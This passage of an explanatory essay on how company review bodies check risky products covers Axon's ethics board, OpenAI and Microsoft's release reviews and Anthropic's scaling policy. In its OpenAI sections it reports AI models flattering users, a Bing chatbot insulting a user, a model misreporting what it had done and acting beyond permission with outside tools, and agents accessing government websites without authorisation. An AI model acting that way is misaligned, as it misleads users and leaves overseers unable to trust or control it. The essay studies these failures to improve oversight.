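Axon, which makes Taser electroshock weapons and most of the body cameras that US police wear, asked an ethics board of outsiders to help it set limits. In 2019 it followed the board's advice and kept face recognition off its cameras. In 2022 its chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan for Taser-armed drones weeks after the board had voted against a much smaller trial, and nine of the board's 12 members resigned. In December 2025, police in Canada began a trial of Axon cameras with face recognition.

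A reviewing body's influence depends on what happens when it objects. If it can only advise, the company can hear the objection and go ahead anyway. A body with the power to delay can hold a product back, for example until the body has reported. A body with a veto can stop the product.

### How the board worked

The task of Axon's AI ethics board was to advise the company on AI for policing, "not to formally approve particular products", according to its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). The board then had eleven members, with backgrounds in computer science, privacy, civil liberties and police work. Axon paid each of them $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two full meetings, although some declined the meeting fee or gave it to charity.

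Axon also committed in writing to let board members discuss any new AI application with substantial ethical risks, consult them before launching a product that raised ethical concerns, and explain its algorithms and training data. This nearly gave the board the power to delay a launch, since Axon was supposed to wait for the discussion, but the commitments set no penalty for skipping that step. Employees with concerns could go to an Axon manager outside the AI team's chain of command, or to a board member who acted as ombudsperson.

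Board members signed confidentiality agreements that let them speak freely about products Axon had made public, but not about those still in development. If Axon dropped a product, they could never discuss it. An advisory board's main sanction is public criticism, so the agreements restricted the board most when a design was easiest to change. The board reported that, in practice, Axon had always let members tell journalists what they wanted to.

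About 40 civil rights groups had asked the board at the outset to declare live face recognition on body cameras "categorically unethical", arguing that no safeguard could make it acceptable. Axon invited civil liberties and racial justice advocates to join the board, but most declined, some because of the confidentiality agreements. The members who joined took a less absolute position.

### What Axon promised in 2019

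The board concluded that face recognition was "not currently reliable enough to ethically justify its use on body-worn cameras". It said no one should deploy the technology until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. Even then, whether such cameras could ever be justified would still be an open question. The board also asked Axon not to develop face matching products, either for cameras or for Axon Evidence, the online service where police store their footage.

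Axon's promise was narrower. It said it would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", according to EFF, which called the decision a pause. The promise did not cover research or the evidence service. Smith's explanation in *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019) was also about the present: "Current face matching technology raises serious ethical concerns." The Policing Project, the New York University centre that staffed the board, described the promise more broadly in the title of its announcement, *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off its products*.

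The decision therefore ruled out the technology only for the time being. Like Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, it was closer to a stop-rule without a numerical threshold. The board preferred to discuss false positives (matching the wrong person) and false negatives (missing someone on the list) instead of "accuracy", because reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. But it set no maximum for either, and Axon did not say who would decide that the technology was ready.

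Axon also gave up less by making the promise than it might seem. The company had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, so it was giving up a possible future product, which is easier than cancelling one with a launch date and a sales team. Still, several police departments and technology companies were moving quickly to deploy face recognition at the time, and Axon's refusal was unusual for a supplier of its size.

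### The vote and the drone announcement

The board spent more than a year on Axon's next contentious idea, a drone that could fire a Taser. In the proposed pilot, police would use the drone only in situations where it might save an officer from using a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the pilot, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Members knew Axon might proceed anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need. They had begun to write a public report.

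On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The company would install them in schools and other public places, alongside surveillance cameras that streamed live video. Police or other responders would steer the drones remotely and could hit a target up to 40 feet (12 metres) away, according to Al Arabiya's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022). If the Taser failed, the drone could ram the attacker, Fortune (2022) reported.

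The board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings. Barry Friedman, its former chair, said he had "begged Rick not to go public" without first consulting the members, which Axon had committed to do (The Markup, *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

In his defence, Smith told the Associated Press that the drone might save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). He later called the drone "an idea, not a product" in a statement published by Police Magazine. That distinction did not matter, because Axon had promised to consult the board when it was "considering" a risky application as well as before a launch, and Smith had announced that development was formally under way.

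### The resignations and the pause

On Sunday 5 June, three days after the announcement, board member Wael Abd-Almageed told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning. Smith then said Axon was pausing the project "in light of feedback". The nine published their joint statement the next day. (A later Associated Press report implies that eight resigned, but the statement carries nine names.) They wrote that they had accepted an advisory role and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but they objected that the company had "bypassed" its commitment to consult them.

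The threat of a public walkout seems to have influenced Axon more than the board's vote had. Smith did not name the resignations as his reason, and the plan had drawn wide criticism, so they may not have been decisive. Resignation is also a sanction that a board can use only once. The members who left lost their access to Axon's plans. They had valued that access because it let them warn police forces and legislators about future products.

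Axon never said it had cancelled the drone. In April 2023 it wrote that it saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" payloads. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground vehicles, The Markup reported. Axon had not shipped any Taser drones by then, and it pledged never to build lethal ones. When a charitable foundation that owned Axon shares proposed that it abandon the project, the company replied that drones could have replaced lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings. Axon did not share the analysis behind that estimate when The Markup asked about it.

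In September 2022 Axon created an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". An Axon executive vice president leads the council, although the company calls it independent. A year later The Markup found no public reports or operating principles from the council, and the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website. Outsiders therefore had much less chance of learning when Axon ignored the council's advice.

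### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

On 2 December 2025 Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of body cameras that match faces against a watch list. The Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* reports that the list had 6,341 people whom police had flagged as violent, armed, likely to escape or otherwise high-risk. A second list added 724 people with serious criminal warrants. About 50 officers wore the cameras, in daylight only, and searches ran when officers switched to active recording during a call or an investigation. The officers did not learn of any matches, and trained reviewers checked the results afterwards at the station.

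The design limited the harm from a wrong match, because no officer would confront someone based on it. It protected bystanders' privacy less, because the software still had to scan their faces. In the European Union, police would need approval from a court or an independent authority for a live search of this kind.

*Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025) describes the trial as "early-stage field research" and "not a launch". Smith argued that the technology had become significantly more accurate, that rules for its use were clearer and that police wanted it. Axon chose Edmonton because its police force already had experience with face recognition, and testing outside the United States would inform later US tests. Smith summarized Axon's 2019 position as "not yet", which is a fair account of what the company had promised.

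The trial is harder to square with the conditions the old board had set.

| Board's condition in 2019 | What was public when the trial began |
|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy | Smith said accuracy had improved significantly but gave no error rates. |
| Equal performance across groups | Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. |
| Evidence of real benefits | Smith cited opinion polls and police leaders' views. The trial itself was meant to test the benefits. |
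| An open, democratic decision | A police oversight commission had reviewed the plan in September. The public announcement came in the week the trial began. |
| Built-in limits on how police can use it | Axon required human review of every match but let each force choose its own watch list. |

Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon should publish its evaluations and that neither police forces nor suppliers should make this decision alone. "They found an agency willing to go ahead and they're just going ahead," he said. He still called a pilot "a great idea". A pilot is worth running because laboratory results reveal little about how a system performs with a moving camera in poor winter light, and the board had insisted on real-world performance. But a pilot can show that a system is good enough only if someone has set the standard beforehand.

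Smith promised a "very low tolerance for misidentification" and accepted that the system would miss some people on the list as a result. If the 50 cameras scanned 2,000 faces a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about two wrong matches a day, or about 60 over a month of live use. A rate of 1% would produce about 20 a day, or about 600 over the month. Either rate could be called low. If the errors fell mostly on darker-skinned residents, an average rate would not show it.

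Competition may have made it harder for Axon to wait. Its nearest rival, Motorola Solutions, said it could also add face recognition to police cameras. Motorola said it had "intentionally abstained" from using the technology to identify people proactively, but it did not rule out doing so later.

### What was known in 2026

In April 2026, CBC News obtained internal documents that identified the supplier of the matching software, which Axon had declined to name, as the Israeli firm Corsight AI. A "critical fault" had stopped the matching for a week, and police had asked to extend the trial by three weeks into January. Biometric Update could not establish whether they got the extension (*Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*). The documents also raised privacy concerns, including language that could allow the sharing of sensitive data, according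 to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026).

Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police force's privacy assessment on the day of the public announcement. She said the force had failed to get her approval, while police maintained that they did not need it at the trial stage (Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*). In their view, they had to submit an assessment but not wait for her answer. She was still reviewing the project in April, months after it started.

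The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the police and had seen the plan in September, said it had no objections because the trial was only a test to collect data. Its chair, Ben Henderson, expected police to report on the results before taking any further action. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis, but Henderson disputed this. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), she called it probably "the most high risk algorithmic surveillance program" she had observed in Canada.

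The police report was still to come in April, so outsiders could not judge whether the software had met the 2019 standards or any others.

### Ethics staff inside technology companies

Employees who work on ethics see products earlier than an outside board does, but their position can be just as weak. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Managers rewarded progress on measurable targets, and ethical problems are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships they relied on. Raising a concern was personally risky, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

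The gains from a launch are usually easier to see than the possible harms. Performance targets add to this imbalance, because an ethics worker who asks for a delay may have to persuade someone whose evaluation depends on the launch.

In *It's about power*, Widder and colleagues (2023) looked beyond specialist ethics staff, surveying 115 people who work on software and interviewing 21, across five continents. Participants' concerns ranged from simple bugs to military and surveillance uses, and some questioned whether their industry should exist. Insecure personal circumstances and their employers' incentives limited what they could do about these concerns. An engineer whose visa or family income depends on the job, for instance, has more to lose by refusing a task.

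Both studies rely on people's accounts of their own workplaces, so they are better evidence of how objections fail than of how often they do. Neither measures how often an objection delays a launch. Documents from the New Mexico case against Meta show a similar failure, in which staff "pushed hard" for parental controls and lost. Google's internal review council had the power to keep a product off the market, but its members were senior executives.

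### Whether an ethics board should have a veto

| Body | Power over the product |
|---|---|
| Axon's ethics board, 2018 to 2022 | Advice, with a promise of consultation that Axon broke |
| Axon's advisory council, since 2022 | Advice on a limited number of products |
| Ethics staff in the study by Ali and colleagues | Mostly persuasion |
| Alberta's privacy commissioner | Disputed: she says police needed her approval, and they say they did not |
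| Axon's chief executive | The decision to proceed, pause or resume |

A veto would have let the board stop the Taser drone, but there are reasons not to give such a board one. Its members worked part-time and could not review every product. They took money from Axon and acknowledged that they did not represent all the communities that police cameras affect. A company might also show less to people who could block its plans, and the board's influence depended on seeing Axon's plans early.

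Giving the board a power to delay would have avoided most of these problems. If Axon had been required to wait for the board's report before announcing anything, Smith could still have gone ahead, but the public would have read the majority's reasons first. The same rule could have required Axon to publish its error rates before the Edmonton trial. The wait would have been some weeks or months, which a company that believed its product could save lives would find hard to accept after a school shooting.

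Any such rule would still depend on the company's willingness to keep it. The board had called for government regulation of face recognition in 2019, arguing that companies could not be left to regulate themselves entirely. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine members who resigned, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop". The dispute in Alberta suggests that such a law would have to specify whether a trial may begin before the regulator has answered.

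## Safety reviews before release at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint board that was supposed to review their most capable models before release, whereas Axon's ethics board could only advise. In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on users in India without the joint board's approval. OpenAI carried out two later reviews, but they had little effect on the launches. In 2024 it squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week before a fixed launch date. In 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o although some of its expert testers felt something was off. OpenAI then promised stricter launch criteria, and in September 2026 it held back a model that had done badly in safety tests.

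### The Deployment Safety Board

The two companies have worked together since 2019, and OpenAI has trained its models on Microsoft's supercomputers. In a document for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that they had established the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, before any law required such a review. It described four steps:

1. The companies agree on capability thresholds. A model that reaches one needs a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which includes its use in another product.
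2. Their teams prepare documents on how they identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. These cover adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and outside evaluations where appropriate.
3. The board reviews the model, including what it turns out to be capable of.
4. Microsoft separately reviews the model inside a particular product, where it can add safeguards such as content filters.

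The board's approval was therefore meant to cover the model itself, while Microsoft's own review covered how a product used it. Microsoft said the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

Neither the document nor the later testimony names the board's members. Microsoft also did not explain what the thresholds were, how many members had to agree, who could waive a review, or whether a trial with a limited number of users counted as a release. Putting a model into a public search engine looks like downstream deployment on any ordinary reading, but a product team in a hurry could have convinced itself that it was only running a test.

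### The test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft gave some Bing users in India access to a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the safety board's clearance. These details come from Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The two journalists conducted more than 100 interviews and obtained internal documents.

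Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, had made the same allegation in June 2024, in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished. He said he had been told that Microsoft lacked approval for the test. He also said the safety board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

At least one user had complained publicly. On 23 November 2022 Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude and had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Mollman, 2023, *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, Fortune). Fortune could not verify the exchange, and it is unclear which model wrote the replies. But they resemble those that made front-page news in February 2023, when the new Bing told a New York Times columnist that it was in love with him.

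Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said at the time that such problems would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That is a fair argument for trials with real users, but Microsoft had already run some, and Gupta's complaint had been on its forum for almost three months. A board that had to approve the wider launch could at least have asked for the complaints from India.

### Microsoft's and OpenAI's accounts

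Microsoft's account of the India tests changed. In February 2023 it said that Sydney was a chat feature "based on earlier models" that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Semafor reported that an early claim that the test markets had produced no complaints was wrong. In June 2024 a Microsoft spokesperson, Frank Shaw, told The New York Times that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

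The 2023 statement may have been true but incomplete, because Microsoft could have started with older models and added GPT-4 later. The 2024 denial was false, and it hurt the people who had raised the issue. At the time, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) called the India test Kokotajlo's "sole specific complaint" in the article and noted that Microsoft denied it, which made the wider criticism of OpenAI look weak.

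Shaw added that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" approved it. This seems inconsistent with Microsoft's statement that the joint board's processes dated from 2021, unless the board later changed its form or name.

OpenAI has said less. According to Windows Central, its lead counsel disputed allegations in a report on Altman's dismissal that also described the India test, but it is unclear which allegations the lawyer meant. Some evidence suggests that Microsoft was in more of a hurry than OpenAI. IANS's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange replies.

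Even so, OpenAI's leaders did not treat the test as a serious breach. According to the New Yorker passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, an employee asked Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, whether she knew about "the breach" in India as she was leaving a board meeting. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said it was "kind of completely ignored".

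### The testimony in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. Several witnesses testified about the safety board at the trial in Oakland, California, in May 2026.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team until 2024, testified that Microsoft had deployed the model in India before the board evaluated it. She did not consider the model a huge risk, but said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Under cross-examination, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company.

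Campbell makes a good argument about precedent. A low-risk model is the easiest to delay for a few weeks, so a company that skips its review is unlikely to insist on one for a more dangerous model with a larger launch planned. The model in this case turned out to be fairly harmless, but the review was supposed to establish that before release.

The counterargument is that a full review of every small trial would slow down useful testing. The companies could have written an exemption, for example for trials with fewer than 1,000 users, a fixed end date and a named person who reads the complaints. Microsoft would then have known which tests it could run without asking, and the board would have known about them.

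McCauley told the court that the directors could not trust the information management gave them. TechCrunch lists the India deployment among the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman in November 2023, although he returned within days. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's team, argued that "what matters is the process issue" and that a company that takes safety rules seriously must carry out the reviews it requires.

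Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", Futurism's *Under Oath* reports. She sent the model to the board anyway, according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026).

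Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to the Piedmont Exedra. If this was the model Murati described, the two accounts conflict, and only Murati's was given under oath. She now runs a competing AI company, but she also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. That makes it harder to dismiss her testimony as motivated by hostility towards him.

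By Murati's account, the safety board worked because a senior executive did not accept a spoken assurance. If she had believed it, the model could have skipped review without anyone signing a waiver. A rule requiring every exemption to be written and copied to the board would have exposed the disagreement at once.

The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The case was about OpenAI's change into a for-profit company, so the verdict did not settle what happened at the safety board.

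### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, in May 2024. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, to a new model. OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post, in an article carried by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet that date.

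Before testing began, OpenAI invited employees to a party to celebrate the model's launch. One person complained that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process."

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, gave a more favourable account. He confirmed that the tests took place in a single week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. His team had prepared for the short schedule in several ways:

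- It held practice runs in the weeks before the launch, so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready.
- It booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.
- It warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reads the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have little time to analyse them.
- It agreed on a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders in April. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

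The fallback plan was a sensible precaution because it gave OpenAI a tested substitute, so executives could withhold the new version and still keep the launch date and party. Otherwise, an alarming result would have forced OpenAI to cancel a public launch, giving executives a strong reason to explain the result away.

But the plan covered only alarming results. In a short test, testers are more likely to find nothing because they haven't looked for long enough, or to find something ambiguous that they have no time to investigate. With fewer test runs, they can rule out only higher failure rates. The schedule also weakened the review of the results, because the group that was supposed to interpret them had less time.

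OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. She said OpenAI had tested extensively, both internally and externally, to meet the voluntary commitments it made to the White House in 2023, and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

Her statement is compatible with the employees' complaints, because a company can promise to test a model before release without specifying how long the testing should last or whether its result can change the release date. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and they objected mainly that the company treated the process as an afterthought. The preparedness representative partly agreed, saying this was "just not the best way to do it" and that his team had concluded, "Let's not do it again." Held said OpenAI would allow more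 time in future.

In September 2024 OpenAI also gave its board's safety committee the power to oversee safety evaluations and delay a launch until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns, according to Fortune (2024). The committee had previously only made recommendations. Its chair was Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

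On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had gone wrong in a detailed post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

Several changes had each looked beneficial on their own. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT as a new training signal, which rewarded the model for replies that users liked. OpenAI thought that together the changes had weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

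Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model's everyday behaviour on fixed sets of questions, and the automated results generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare how small groups of users respond to the old and new versions, people seemed to like the update. But some of the expert testers who had talked to the model at length thought its behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test that measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

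A few testers had doubts about an OpenAI update whose metrics were good. OpenAI launched it, mainly because users had responded well, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

The numbers were weaker evidence than they appeared. People tend to like flattery, so a flattering model does well in a test of whether users like it. The A/B tests also measured much the same thing as the new training signal, so they were poorly suited to detecting its side effects. Only the expert testers provided evidence that did not depend on user approval or on a fixed list of questions. OpenAI counted their objection as one weak signal against two strong ones, although it was the signal most likely to reveal this kind of fault.

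OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began fully restoring the old version, which took about a day. It could do this because it still controlled the model, but restoring the old version did not help people who had already acted on bad advice.

### What OpenAI changed in its launch criteria

In the same post, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. Its safety review would treat hallucination (stating falsehoods as facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence came from indirect measurements or testers' judgement and A/B tests looked good. OpenAI also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, let some users try new versions early and give feedback, and announce even small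 updates.

These changes directly address what went wrong in April. But OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object to stop a launch, or who decides when testers disagree.

Suppose ten testers try each update. Each has a 10% chance of disliking a sound update and a 40% chance of noticing the fault in a flawed one, and they judge independently. If two objections are enough to delay a launch, the rule delays about 95% of flawed updates and about 26% of sound ones. Requiring four objections delays only about 1% of sound updates but misses about 38% of flawed ones. A company that releases updates often would feel strong pressure to choose the second rule, or to set no fixed number and argue about each case.

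### The model OpenAI held back in 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026). The Associated Press called the decision a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) described it as a cancellation and reported that the company would focus on the safety of later, more capable models.

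GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Jain said it had got worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

In 2025 OpenAI promised to treat deception, among other problems, as a reason to block a launch. The decision is consistent with those new criteria, but OpenAI has not publicly attributed it to them. The case was also easier than the one in April 2025, because GPT-6.1 Astra did poorly on the company's own tests. The harder part of the promise is to hold back a model with good test results because testers felt something was wrong, and no public case shows OpenAI doing that.

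OpenAI was also under unusual pressure to be careful. It had recently disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. A week before the announcement it had paused training of its most advanced models, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the following day. A launch that went wrong would have been very damaging then. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have made the same decision in a quieter month, with a rival about to release a similar model.

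A release review also does little about risks that arise during testing. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which OpenAI staff worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models at that stage. If an agent can reach the internet while it is being tested, it can do damage before anyone reviews it for release.

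Outside researchers mostly welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem, according to Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate peculiar because no one would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

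### Skipped, squeezed and outweighed

| Release | What happened to the review | Pressure against it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Microsoft did not wait for it | Microsoft's plans for Bing | The test went ahead, and Microsoft later denied it had used GPT-4 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI fitted the tests into one week | A launch date set in advance | Launch on schedule, with some features held back |
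| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI set aside some testers' concerns | Good test results and approval from users | Launch, then withdrawal within days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results stopped the launch | A planned October launch | No release |

The India test is the clearest override, because Microsoft ignored a rule that both companies had accepted. It is also the easiest to prevent. If staff cannot connect an unreleased model to a public product without a signed approval in the system, a product team cannot skip the review by accident or by calling the launch a test. OpenAI may have had little power to impose such a control in 2022, since it trained its models on Microsoft's computers.

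A lock of that kind would not have helped with GPT-4o in 2024, because the model was reviewed and passed. OpenAI needed a minimum amount of testing and a rule that delayed the launch if the testing was incomplete. The fallback version would still have been useful, since OpenAI could have launched it while continuing to test the newer one.

The April 2025 update is the hardest case to prevent with a rule. OpenAI had the warning and time to consider it, and made a judgement that many product teams would have made. Letting testers delay a launch would have helped, though it would also have led to some false alarms. Still, delaying a routine update by a few days is much less disruptive than withdrawing one already in use.

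In all three cases the companies judged their own releases. McCauley told the court that leaving such decisions to one chief executive was "very suboptimal" when the public good was at stake, and she called for stronger regulation. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) also calls for regulation, in the form of mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Such a law might have covered the India test, if it counted a trial with real users as a release. It would probably not have covered the April 2025 update, which made an existing model more flattering but not much more capable.

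## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its removal in 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause developing and releasing its models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. This stop-rule went further than OpenAI's release reviews because it could halt training as well as a launch. Anthropic withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026. Its current policy requires a delay in only two situations, both of which depend on what competitors are doing. In November 2026 the company nevertheless delayed training its next model and presented the delay as voluntary.

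### How the 2023 policy worked

The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's frontier safety framework. In a post on the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it had written "if-then" commitments to prepare for risks that did not yet exist. If a model passed a capability threshold, the company would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL).

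ASL-3, for example, mainly addresses people with modest resources who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. For a model approaching that ability, the policy worked roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic tests the model. From October 2024 it had to make a positive case that the model was still far enough below the threshold.
2. If the model has passed the threshold, or Anthropic cannot rule this out, the company introduces the ASL-3 safeguards. These include filters on requests and answers, and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned values that someone would need to run a copy.
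3. If Anthropic cannot put adequate safeguards in place before it reaches the next level, it pauses development and deployment.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, says the first version included this duty to pause and indicates that it remained through version 2.2.

Anthropic credits the policy with forcing it to build better filters, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic had defined only the levels below ASL-4 in detail, so for the most dangerous future models it had promised to wait for safeguards that nobody had yet specified.

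Under the current version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic created to help keep the company to its mission. Anthropic describes its governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones. If the same procedure applied before 2026, the board could end the promise to pause over the trust's objection.

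Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. It does not have to give advance notice, whereas Alex Turner's draft terms for Google would have required 30 days' notice to staff.

### The changes of 2024 and 2025

When Anthropic issued version 2.0 in October 2024, it admitted that it had missed some of its own requirements. Anthropic (2026) still lists four failures on its page of policy updates:

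- The company finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It changed the tasks it used to test a model's autonomy without updating the policy that specified them.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step.
- Tests in one field were not designed to establish the required safety margin, which allowed for a sixfold increase in scale.

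Anthropic concluded that none of these failures posed more than minimal risk, which is probably true of the three-day delay. It deserves credit for disclosing them, since outsiders could hardly have found out otherwise. But it then rewrote three of the four requirements it had missed. It extended the testing interval to six months, replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement, and clarified the wording on autonomy tests. For the missing techniques, it responded mainly by keeping better track of its own practice. There were good reasons for some of these changes, because frequent deadlines had left less time for thorough tests and nobody could measure the margin reliably.

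In March 2025 the company also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This gave it more flexibility, but it could now approach a threshold without having decided how to recognise it.

The next change came on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic amended a footnote on which thieves the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence, and the amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first relevant models.

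Anthropic explained that catastrophic misuse of this kind would require many people to have access to a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them that access, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights. This argument about probability is reasonable, but a single thief could also give many people such a model by posting the weights online, and Anthropic could not withdraw it. The company published the amendment and called it minor. Nothing public shows whether it could have met the wider standard in time.

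By early 2026 a more demanding part of the policy was close to applying. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required the company to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risks anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

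### What version 3.0 put in place of the promise

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises three of its four thresholds.

| What the AI system can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | Make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
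| Help attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing make novel weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for much stronger attackers |
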